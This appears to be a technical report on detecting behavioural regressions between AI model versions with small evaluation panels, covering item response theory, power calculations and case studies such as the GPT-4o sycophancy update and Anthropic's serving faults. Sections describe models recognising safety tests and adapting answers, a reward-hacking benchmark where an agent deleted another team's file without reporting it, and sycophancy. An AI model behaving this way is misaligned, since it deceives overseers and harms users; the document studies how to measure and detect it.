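| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
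| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection reduced the number of items needed by between 80% (SimpleSafetyTests) and 99.9% (AIR-Bench). Fixed panels reduced it by between 80% and 99.8% at the same standard. On HarmBench, however, random items did just as well. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached it when the researchers stopped at about 3,000.

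The small number of calibration models may be part of the reason. With 10 of the 29 models held out, only 19 were left to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 items, so an item can look highly discriminating by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their models in half and fitting each half separately. On the AdvBench benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised the figure to 68%. However, adaptive selection worked better on WMDP than on SafetyBench, even though both had equally few models.

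Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates separate models whose raw scores are all near the maximum. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile conversations written by people, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, and their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this separation comes from the change of scale from percentages to abilities. On 1,000 items, a model scoring 95.7% gives 43 unsafe answers and a model scoring 99.9% gives one, so the difference is clear without IRT. The two-parameter model does add some information. It gives more weight to failures on discriminating items, so two models with the same score can have different abilities. The study does not report repeat runs, which would show whether the order among the safest models is stable.

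As with capability benchmarks, a panel that ranks different models well may still miss a change within one family. If a panel ranks ten models but swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, it puts five neighboring pairs in the wrong order, yet the rank correlation is still 0.94. Successive versions of one model are likely to be neighbors in the ranking.

Six items are also too few to show a change in a single model. If both versions answer each item once, a two-sided McNemar test at the 5% level detects a change only if all six results flip in the same direction. Scoring each answer only as safe or unsafe also hides some changes, because an answer that goes from mildly to severely harmful is unsafe both times.

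Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide more direct evidence about similar models. They estimated that a 40-item ability test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs of their 134 models on at least one benchmark. Of the 41 pairs it could not distinguish, 24 were snapshots or different sizes of models from the same company. But across the full set of items, the two models in each of these 41 pairs gave different results on a median of 1,052 items. Some of these differences would be random variation, since each model answered each item once. To test item-by-item comparison, the researchers collected 500 new answers from each of 16 endpoints, matched them with saved answers, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

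They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. The error for refusal strictness was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items, and the improvement was smaller for the other two factors. The online post describes these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation of ability. That is implausibly precise, since even the 25 well-matched items in the earlier example gave a standard error of 0.27. The figures are more likely on a score scale from 0 to 1, which would make the error for refusal strictness 4.7 percentage points. If the errors for two versions were independent, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 19 points or more.

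### How many runs a rare failure takes

If a model gives an unsafe answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 runs, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

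Comparing two small rates takes even more runs. For independent samples from the two versions, the earlier power calculation becomes

n = 7.84 × (p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)) / (p_new − p_old)²

where n is the number of runs per version for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The results are approximate, particularly when a sample contains only a few failures.

| Baseline failure rate | New failure rate | Runs per version |
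|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,060 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 10% | 97 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 |

Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. In the best case for the first row, the new version fails on every prompt the baseline failed on and on an equal number of others. Even then, detecting the change takes about 7,800 prompts, far more than a small panel contains.

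A small panel can still catch a large increase in the failure rate. Suppose the baseline has a known failure rate of 0.1% and the tester raises an alarm if the new version fails at least twice in 100 runs. If the rate hasn't changed, this rule raises a false alarm about 0.5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, the rule detects the change 96% of the time. If it has only doubled, to 0.2%, the rule detects the change less than 2% of the time.

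A tester can also use prompts that cause failures more often, such as known attacks. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 200 runs per version if the initial rate is 10%, compared with 23,500 if it is 0.1%. This works only if the update affects attack prompts and ordinary prompts similarly. A developer who trains a new version to resist particular attacks could lower the panel's failure rate without changing the rate in ordinary use.

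### More runs or more scenarios

The limit of 3/n applies to a whole range of situations only if each run uses a different situation drawn at random from that range. Safety tests of agents often break this condition by repeating scenarios, because realistic ones take a lot of work to build.

The table compares three ways of using 300 runs. The middle column is for a model that always misbehaves in 1% of possible scenarios and never in the rest. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of scenarios in which a model always misbehaves, if the tester sees no failures.

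| Design | Chance of seeing the misbehavior | Largest share of failing scenarios after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, once each | 95% | 1% |
| 100 scenarios, three times each | 63% | 3% |
| 25 scenarios, 12 times each | 22% | 11% |

With 25 scenarios, the chance of catching the failure stays at 22% no matter how often the tester repeats them. If the model instead misbehaved at random in 1% of runs, regardless of scenario, all three designs would have a 95% chance of catching it. Real failures probably fall between these extremes, and a tester rarely knows where in advance.

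Gray Swan's tracker includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

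Each scenario can contribute up to 4 points to the average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, which could mean that it cheats every time in one scenario and almost never in the others, or in about one run in 25 in every scenario. A developer would respond differently to these two cases, so scores for individual scenarios are more useful than the average. More repeats would help distinguish the cases but would not reveal how many other scenarios lead the model to cheat.

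Claude Opus 5, the version before Opus 5.5, scored 14.1%. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, about the width expected from 140 independent runs. If the Opus 5 score is also based on the equivalent of 140 independent runs, the 10-point difference is about three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The benchmark cannot distinguish scores as close as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Detecting a real difference of that size would take about 16,400 independent runs of each model.

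### When the model recognizes the test

A safety score can change because a new version is better at recognizing tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them. A model that detects a test may give the answers testers want instead of behaving as it would in ordinary use.

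If a model recognizes a share r of the test items, the panel's failure rate is

r × (failure rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it does not)

Suppose both versions fail 1% of the time when they recognize a test and 10% of the time when they don't. The baseline recognizes 20% of the items, so its measured failure rate is 8.2%. The new version recognizes 80%, so its measured rate is 2.8%. The panel shows an improvement, although both versions would still fail 10% of the time with users whose requests they don't mistake for tests. If the new version recognized 90% of the items and its failure rate on the rest had doubled to 20%, the panel would still show an improvement, to 2.9%. More items and more runs would make these figures more precise but would not correct the bias caused by the difference in test recognition.

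Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect this kind of behavior from patterns of answers. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, and others only for one category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. The items came from HarmBench.

Their main method, person-fit, measures how improbable a model's results are given its estimated ability. Suppose a model should pass an easy item 95% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. It has a 76% chance of passing only the easy item and a 1% chance of passing only the hard one, although both results give a score of one out of two. The researchers flagged a model if its results were more unusual than those of 90% of the ordinary models, which sets the false-alarm rate at 10%.

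This method caught 90% of the runs in which the model was more cautious in one category and 97% of the runs with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was more cautious on everything, because their results looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model. Comparing each model's estimated ability on 40 items with its earlier estimate caught 84% of those runs, and the two methods together caught at least 94% of the runs of every type.

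Comparing abilities cannot show why a model became more cautious. A version that is safer everywhere would produce the same shift as one that is safer only in tests, so the method is more useful for checking a supposedly unchanged model than for judging an update. The models in the experiment were also following a simple instruction, and the researchers expect models trained to vary their behavior to be harder to detect.

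Realistic items can make a test harder for a model to recognize. AIAIAI.FYI points out that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test to the model. Gray Swan keeps its items private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it harder for a later version to recognize them. A tester can record how often each version mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and be more cautious about a changed score if that rate has also changed. But a model might recognize a test without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Where privacy rules allow, samples of ordinary use provide a comparison that does not depend on the model mistaking a test for real work.

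## How a compressed panel misses the behavior that changed

Compressed panels often estimate scores well, so a tester might expect them to detect changes well too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Past models differ from one another along a few dimensions, such as general ability.
2. A new version differs from its predecessor along the same dimensions.
3. Items that did not separate past models will not separate the new version from the old one.
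4. A panel that measures those few dimensions is therefore enough to detect a change.

The evidence that past models differ along a few dimensions is good, but the evidence that updates change models along those same dimensions is much weaker. Items that never distinguished past models can distinguish the next pair of versions.

### Do past models differ along a few dimensions?

Kipnis and colleagues found a single common factor that had a rank correlation of 0.94 with total scores. They also tested how much the choice of items matters by drawing 10,000 random panels of each size from six benchmarks and fitting a regression from panel scores to full scores. With about 200 items or fewer, the median error was below 3 points on every benchmark. They conclude that most items are informative and that much of their information overlaps.

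Other results on score estimation are consistent with this. Hofmann and colleagues report that adaptive tests on MMLU were more valid and less noisy than standard tests with fifty times as many items. The fixed panels from the Meta study also worked for agents that were not used in the calibration.

On the safety benchmarks in the last section, three factors still left 23% of the variance in abilities unexplained. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, gave language models Brazil's national school-leaving exam and estimated four abilities, one for each area of knowledge. Models with the same accuracy did not necessarily have the same four abilities.

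The share of variance that a factor explains also depends on which models the tester compares. Suppose general ability contributes a standard deviation of 15 points to the calibration models' scores on some skill, and everything else contributes 3 points. General ability then explains 225/(225 + 9), or 96%, of the variance. Suppose an update then changes the score by 1 point through general ability and by 3 points through everything else. General ability accounts for 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the sum of the two squared changes. A panel designed to measure general ability would therefore capture the smaller part of the update's effect.

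### Do updates move models along the same dimensions?

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli compared the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 with the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3 on 431 questions that were informative for both pairs of models. Score changes on individual questions had a correlation of only 0.11 between the two families, so changes in one explain about 1% of the variance in the other. If both updates had only raised general ability, the correlation should have been much higher, because scores would have risen most on the same discriminating, medium-difficulty questions. Regression toward the mean may explain part of the 0.11, since scores on questions that are hard for both families tend to rise in both.

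A small number of dimensions could still describe the changes, despite the low correlation. If one update improved only law and the other only physics, their changes would be uncorrelated, but two abilities would describe both. Subject does explain some of the difference, as Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. But an item's subject was only weakly associated with whether it improved, stayed the same or got worse (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.12 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen). The comparison also covers just two updates of small models from different companies, so it does not show how similar two updates within one family would be.

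Xu and Wu found that between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on their 500 SuperGPQA questions rose by 2.3 points, but the score on the 57 medicine questions fell by 3.2. The medicine score then rose by 6.2 points with the update to GPT-5.6 Sol. The score on six law questions rose by 24 points in the first update and fell by 6 in the second, but six questions are too few to say much about law in general. The medicine result is more reliable because, with 50 runs per question, run-to-run variation would typically move that score by about one point at most.

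### Why a single ability moves every item the same way

An item response model with one ability cannot represent an update that improves some items and damages others. In the two-parameter model, the odds of passing an item satisfy

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

If the item's discrimination a and difficulty b stay fixed while ability changes from θ_old to θ_new, the difficulty cancels out:

change in ln(P / (1 − P)) = a × (θ_new − θ_old)

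Discriminations are normally positive, so every item's pass probability moves in the same direction as ability, and items can differ only in how far they move. An item with a negative discrimination would move the other way, but testers usually remove such items because they suspect a wrong answer key.

Xu and Wu point out this limitation in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an anonymous study of 18 GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The study fitted a dynamic item response model to trace ability over time, then estimated how much pass probabilities had changed for items of different difficulty and discrimination. The item response model gave each GPT model a single ability value, so all the estimated changes between any two GPT models had to go in the same direction. This result is therefore not evidence that the updates caused no losses. According to Xu and Wu,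 the study acknowledges that finding changes in both directions would require an analysis of the observed flips. Its data could not support one because each GPT model had answered each item only once.

A stable ability estimate can hide a lot of behavioral change. Suppose a panel has 40 items, each with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, and the baseline version passes each item 70% of the time. An update improves the model's reasoning but makes it worse at following exact formats.

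| Items | Baseline pass rate | New pass rate | New pass rate predicted by IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reasoning items | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| 20 format items | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Expected passes out of 40 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

When all items have the same discrimination, the ability estimate depends only on the number of passes. Both versions have 28 passes, so both get an estimate of 0.56. The standard error is also the same, at 0.23, because its formula uses the predicted pass rates. The two results are therefore identical even though every item in the panel has changed by 20 points. More runs would narrow the error bars but would not separate the estimates.

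### More abilities, residual checks and item-level reports

One remedy is to fit more abilities. With separate abilities for reasoning and format, the baseline in the example would be at (0.56, 0.56) and the new version at (1.46, 0), which correctly shows that reasoning improved and format-following got worse. But the fit can separate the two abilities only if the calibration models varied in them separately. If every past model that reasoned better also followed formats better, the response matrix would contain no evidence that one ability can change without the other.

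Extra abilities also require more calibration models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data psychologists developed the standard methods for.

A tester can also keep the simple model and check its residuals, the differences between observed and predicted results. In the example, the simple model predicts that the new version will pass 14 of the 20 format items, but it passes about 10, a gap of 1.95 standard errors. Running each item five times would give about 50 passes out of 100 instead of the predicted 70, a gap of 4.4 standard errors.

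The tester has to group the items by skill to find this gap. The person-fit check from the last section would miss it, because all 40 items have the same predicted pass rate, which makes every pattern with 28 passes equally probable.

*CurveShift* (2026) applies this idea to progress in AI agents. It starts with a Rasch model and adds a term that lets newer models do better or worse on hard items than their ability predicts. One of its datasets measures difficulty by how long people took on each task, so the difficulty values do not depend on the models' results. The new term and the hard items' discrimination could explain the same results, so the researchers could not reliably estimate both together. They held the ability estimates and the hard items' discrimination fixed instead. A tester who lets the discriminations vary freely could miss the same kind of change, because the discrimination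 estimates could absorb it.

The simplest remedy is to report each item's results for both versions, as in the churn studies. This requires no assumption about abilities, although it takes repeated runs to distinguish real changes from noise. But no analysis of a panel's results can reveal a change on an item the panel leaves out.

### What the filters remove

Many methods discard part of the bank before they choose a panel. Kipnis and colleagues removed very easy items, items unrelated to the total score, and items whose results had a standard deviation below 1%. With fewer than 7,000 models, this last rule removes only items on which every model had the same result.

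Dropping an item that every model passes makes sense for scoring, because the item adds the same amount to every score. Dropping an item unrelated to the total score also makes sense, because its answer key may be wrong. But such an item may instead test something that the other items don't, such as refusing a particular request or writing dates in a particular format, and an update can change that behavior alone.

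Testers who remove ceiling items assume that the next version will resemble the calibration models. If 400 models all pass an item, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of similar models would fail it. That bound doesn't apply to a version whose training has just damaged the skill the item tests. Ceiling items are insensitive to very small changes in a model, much like the prompts with one settled answer that Chauvin and colleagues used, but they are good at detecting the complete loss of a skill.

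A tester who kept only the questions with mixed results on the old version would have missed about half or more of the changes Cacioli found between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Qwen 2.5 failed 953 of the 2,000 questions in all ten runs and passed 763 in all ten, which left 284 with mixed results. Cacioli counted 560 reliable changes. Even if all 284 mixed questions were among them, the other 276 (49%) were questions that Qwen 2.5 had always passed or always failed. Cacioli's index is lenient, so some of the 560 changes may be noise, but the median change was 90 percentage points.

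This filter uses one model's repeated runs, while Kipnis and colleagues compared thousands of models. An item that is constant for Qwen 2.5 may separate other models and so survive Kipnis and colleagues' filter. The size of the loss therefore depends on the filter, and Cacioli's data do not measure it for the Kipnis filter.

The way Xu and Wu screened benchmarks had a similar effect. It also excluded GPQA Diamond and IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, so their results provide little evidence about how often updates break behaviors that had been almost perfectly reliable.

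### The chance of leaving out every affected item

If an update affects a share s of a large bank, a random panel of n items includes none of the affected items with probability

(1 − s)ⁿ

For s = 1% and n = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table gives the probability for other cases.

| Share of bank affected | 30-item panel | 100-item panel | 300-item panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
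| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A tester can miss the change even when the panel includes an affected item. When 1% of the bank is affected, a 100-item panel contains one affected item on average. Even if that item goes from always passing to always failing, the panel's score falls by only one point, so the tester has to look at the item itself.

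A random panel has the same chance of including the affected items wherever they are in the bank, but a filtered panel's chance depends on whether the filter removed them. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, an update breaks ten of them, and a filter removes the 500 items that past models nearly always passed. The tester then draws 100 items at random from the other 500. The table gives the exact chance that the panel contains none of the ten.

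| Affected items that survive the filter | Unfiltered random panel | Filtered panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 10% |
| 5 of 10 | 35% | 33% |
| 2 of 10 | 35% | 64% |
| 0 of 10 | 35% | 100% |

The filter helps if more than half of the affected items pass it, as they might after an update that slightly changes the model's ability. If the update breaks only things that past models did reliably, the filtered panel will miss the change every time, even if it is run more often or draws more items from the half that passed the filter. An unfiltered panel of 300 items would miss all ten affected items less than 3% of the time.

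Clustering can have a similar effect without removing anything in advance. If a small group of format items had the same pass and fail pattern as a large group of arithmetic items on past models, both groups would fall into one cluster. The item nearest the center would probably be an arithmetic item, and its result would represent both groups even after an update made the model fail the format items.

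### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Tests have missed or misread changes in several well-documented cases. Testing can fail because no item brings out the changed behavior, the scoring rule does not register it, the sample is too small or comes from the wrong place, or people release the model despite the evidence. A compressed panel drawn from the same tests would have had the same gaps, although none of these cases involved one.

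When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, a switch in its usual answer from "prime" to "composite" looked like a loss of skill. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that the model labeled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March 2023 and 2.4% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* adds that in its March answers, GPT-4 listed a number's possible factors and then stated a conclusion without checking them. GPT-3.5 switched its usual answer in the opposite direction over the same period.

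Half the numbers in their later test were ordinary composites. If the results for primes were the same as before, accuracy on the composites must have risen from about 70% to nearly 100%. The mix of items then determines what the average shows:

| Share of primes in the test | March accuracy | June accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95 points |
| 50% | 84.0% | 51.1% | −33 points |
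| 24% | 76.9% | 76.4% | about 0 |
| 11% | 73.4% | 89.1% | +16 points |

About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range the study used, are prime. On numbers drawn at random from that range, GPT-4 would have appeared to improve.

Although the sample was large and the scoring was correct, the test failed because every item had the same right answer, so a tester could not distinguish a skill from a habit of giving that answer. A balanced test would still have hidden the cause if the tester had looked only at the average. Separate scores for primes and composites would have shown accuracy rising on one and falling sharply on the other.

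### GPT-4o's sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran before the release. They covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old version. The tests of behavior generally looked good, and so did the A/B test.

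Although some OpenAI researchers were working on problems related to sycophancy, the company's release process had no test for it, so no method of choosing a panel from the existing tests could have made up for the gap.

The scoring in the A/B test failed as well. People often like an answer that agrees with them, so a more sycophantic model can earn better ratings. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and OpenAI believes this probably amplified the problem. The company was training the model partly on user approval and then checking the result with the same measure. A larger A/B test would have measured approval more precisely without revealing why it was a flawed measure.

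The decision rule also failed. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, though they had not identified sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favorable numbers and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI has since said it will block a release if qualitative evidence points to behavior problems, even when the A/B test looks good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to expand its evaluations.

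### Anthropic's server faults

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some Claude models give worse answers, though the company had not released new versions of them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account, describes each one:

- From August 5, the company's systems sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer prompts. About 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers at first. A routine change on August 29 made the problem much worse, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the 16% peak was for the worst single hour, on August 31.
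- From August 25, an incorrect setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code.
- Also in late August, new code exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The model could sometimes drop the most probable token. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

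Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Scoring only the final answer hides these mistakes, because a model that makes an error and then corrects it still gets full marks. Another fault put Thai characters in English answers. A rule that looked for them could have caught this fault on almost any item, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters.

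A 100-item panel sent to the live service could also have missed the routing fault because of sampling. During the early phase, the panel would have had a 55% chance of sending at least one item to a wrong server, and one bad answer in 100 would have looked like ordinary noise. At the peak, about 16 of the 100 items would have gone to the wrong servers. If half of those had failed as a result, the score would have dropped by 8 points, which is close to the smallest change a panel of this size can reliably detect.

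Repeated requests would not always have been independent either, because after one request in a conversation went to a wrong server, the next ones usually did too. Some users therefore got many bad answers while others got none. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users, since tests run elsewhere can miss a routing fault.

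Anthropic also had trouble acting on the evidence it had. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident record, credits detailed user reports with helping the company find the faults.

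### A narrow test set in Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, again without a change in the models' weights. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints to three product changes. In one of them, made in March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Its tests had detected slightly worse results, but it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change a month later. The fault was in the decision rule, not in the tests.

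The second change contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. The bug appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. It passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A panel that starts every item in a new session could not have triggered the bug, however many items it had.

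The third change most closely resembles a compressed panel missing a regression. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. After several weeks of internal testing found no regressions in the evaluations it had chosen to run, Anthropic released the change on April 16. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. It does not say how many evaluations it ran or how uncertain the figure is, and a drop on one test among many can be chance. But the same evaluation showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely.

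## Assembling a panel and testing it on known changes

A tester can find out how much a panel misses before relying on it. The work has five steps:

1. List the changes that matter and the smallest size of each that is worth catching.
2. Set a false-alarm rate for the whole release and divide it among the tests.
3. Choose items that cover every change on the list.
4. Write down the decision rule before running the new version.
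5. Run the panel on unchanged versions and on deliberately altered ones.

A company whose software reads a model's answers might list these changes as ones it needs to detect: a fall in the share of correctly formatted answers from 99% to 95%, the loss of certain refusals, and a 5-point drop in general ability. If the budget is too small to detect one of them, the team learns this in advance and can pay for more runs or check for that change another way.

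### Choosing items under constraints

Test designers call the third step automated test assembly. Adema, Boekkooi-Timminga and van der Linden (1991), in *Achievement test construction using 0-1 linear programming*, give each item a variable x, which is 1 if the item is in the test and 0 if it is not. A computer then searches for the values of x that make the test as useful as possible without breaking any of the designer's rules. For a 100-item panel, the problem might be to maximize

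Σ s × x

subject to

- Σ x = 100
- Σ x over the format items ≥ 15
- Σ x over the refusal items ≥ 15
- Σ x over each group of near-duplicates ≤ 1
- Σ t × x ≤ the time available

Here s is the value of an item, such as its Fisher information about ability or its signal per run for a particular change, and t is the time the item takes to run.

In one example, Adema and colleagues assembled a 40-item English test from a simulated bank of 600. They required 14 vocabulary, 16 grammar and 10 reading items, exactly 16 multiple-choice questions, a total time of at most 25 minutes, and no more than one item from a group of ten on the same topic. The program maximized the smallest Fisher information about ability across three ability levels, and it took 26.5 seconds on a 1980s computer. To monitor a model, a tester could replace the three ability levels with the changes on the list, so that the program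 maximizes the signal for whichever change the panel detects worst.

*Automated Test Assembly in R* (Becker, Debeer and colleagues, 2021) presents a free software package that turns such requirements into constraints and passes them to a solver.

Adema and colleagues point out that content constraints don't improve accuracy when all items measure a single ability. In monitoring, the constraints are essential because an update can change one behavior without changing general ability. Without them, a program that maximizes information also tends to choose the same items repeatedly. *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems* (von Davier, 2026) reports a simulation of 500 rounds of test assembly from a bank of 1,000 items. The methods that maximized information used about 120 items and left the rest essentially unused. A stronger penalty for reusing items made usage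 a third less concentrated but reduced the information by 27%.

### A panel with 2,000 calls per release

The design below is an example, not a recommended allocation. It assumes the team has already run the baseline version on the full bank, with at least as many runs per item as the new version will get on the panel.

| Part of the panel | Calls | Should detect | Could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
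| 100 fixed ability items, 4 runs each | 400 | An average change of about 5 points on these items | A change in anything these items don't test |
| 200 freshly drawn random items, 2 runs each | 400 | An average change of about 7 points on the whole bank | A smaller average change |
| 100 ceiling items, 2 runs each | 200 | A general fall from 98% to 93%, or the complete break of an item in the panel | One item that falls to 50% |
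| 10 safety behaviors, 10 scenarios each, 10 runs per scenario | 1,000 | A rise in one behavior's failure rate from 0.1% to 5% | A rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, or failures in rare situations |

The figures for the ability and random items use the earlier formulas for 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, with the same invented variances (V = 0.05 and W = 0.15). For the ability items, the standard error is √(0.15/400), or 1.9 points, so the smallest detectable change is 5.4 points. If every ability item had a pass rate near 50%, W would be 0.5 and the smallest detectable change would be about 10 points. Because the team did not choose these 100 items at random, the result applies only to them.

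The random items support a claim about the whole bank. Their standard error is √((0.05 + 0.15/2)/200), or 2.5 points, so the smallest detectable change is 7 points. Drawing new items at each release also gives the team repeated chances to find a break that affects few items. If an update breaks 1% of the bank, a draw of 200 items has a 13% chance of including none of the broken ones. The chance that three separate draws all miss them is only 0.2%, whereas a fixed panel that misses them once will miss them at every release. The later draws help only if the team still compares the model with a version from before the break.

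The team could apply two rules to the ceiling items. The first raises an alarm if at least 9 of the 200 runs fail, which happens 2% of the time if the true pass rate is still 98% and 94% of the time if it has fallen to 93%. The second flags any item that fails both of its runs. It catches every item that now always fails, 64% of items whose pass rate falls to 20%, and 25% of those that fall to 50%. Across 100 unchanged items, it raises a false alarm about 4% of the time.

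Those false-alarm rates hold only if the items really have a 98% pass rate. An item with a true pass rate of 80% has an 11% chance of passing all ten runs, so a team that uses ten runs to select ceiling items will include some weaker ones. The team should choose the items with one set of runs and estimate their pass rates with another.

The team tests each of the ten safety behaviors with 100 runs. If the baseline failure rate is 0.1%, a threshold of two failures gives a 4.5% chance of at least one false alarm across the ten behaviors. If the baseline rate is 1%, the team needs to raise the threshold to five failures to avoid frequent false alarms. The test then detects a rise in the failure rate to 10% about 98% of the time, but a rise to 5% only 56% of the time.

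Ten scenarios are also very few. If none of them produces a failure, the model could still misbehave every time in up to 26% of similar situations, at 95% confidence. Running 100 scenarios once each would lower that limit to 3% for the same number of calls.

If the team used all these limits together, almost one in five unchanged releases would raise at least one false alarm. The team could tighten the limits to a 1% false-alarm rate, but the smallest detectable change would rise from 5.4 to 6.6 points on the ability items and from 7 to 8.5 on the random items. Or it could keep the limits and set aside calls to repeat any part that raises an alarm.

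The decision rule also has to cover unclear results. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. Suppose the team wants to catch a 5-point drop on the ability items, where the 95% confidence interval extends 3.8 points to either side of the result. An observed drop of 1 point would pass because the interval excludes a 5-point drop. A drop of 5 points would fail because the interval excludes zero. A drop of 3 points would be inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and 5, and the team would run more items instead of counting the result as a pass.

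### Running an unchanged version twice

To measure false alarms, the team runs the same version twice and applies the decision rule as if the second run came from a new release. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows why the formulas alone are not enough. The study split data from users' conversations with an agent into halves with no real difference, then compared the halves on seven measures. A test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift a rate. After the researchers grouped the turns by user and set the alarm limits using half of the splits, the false-alarm rate on the other half was 4.5%.

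It takes about 60 comparisons without a false alarm to show, at 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. With the 2,000-call panel, 60 separate pairs of runs would take 240,000 calls. Running the unchanged version ten times and comparing every run with every other gives 45 pairs for 20,000 calls, but because the pairs share runs, they provide less evidence than 45 separate ones. The team should also spread the runs over several days to include differences in server load.

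Estimating noise from whatever unchanged comparisons are available can be misleading. *SPRING-5* (2026), a benchmark for methods that repair the documentation of agents' tools, first estimated noise from cases where a method had left the text unchanged. Those cases covered only some groups of tools, and they made one model look less than half as noisy as another. *SPRING-5* now recommends measuring noise directly.

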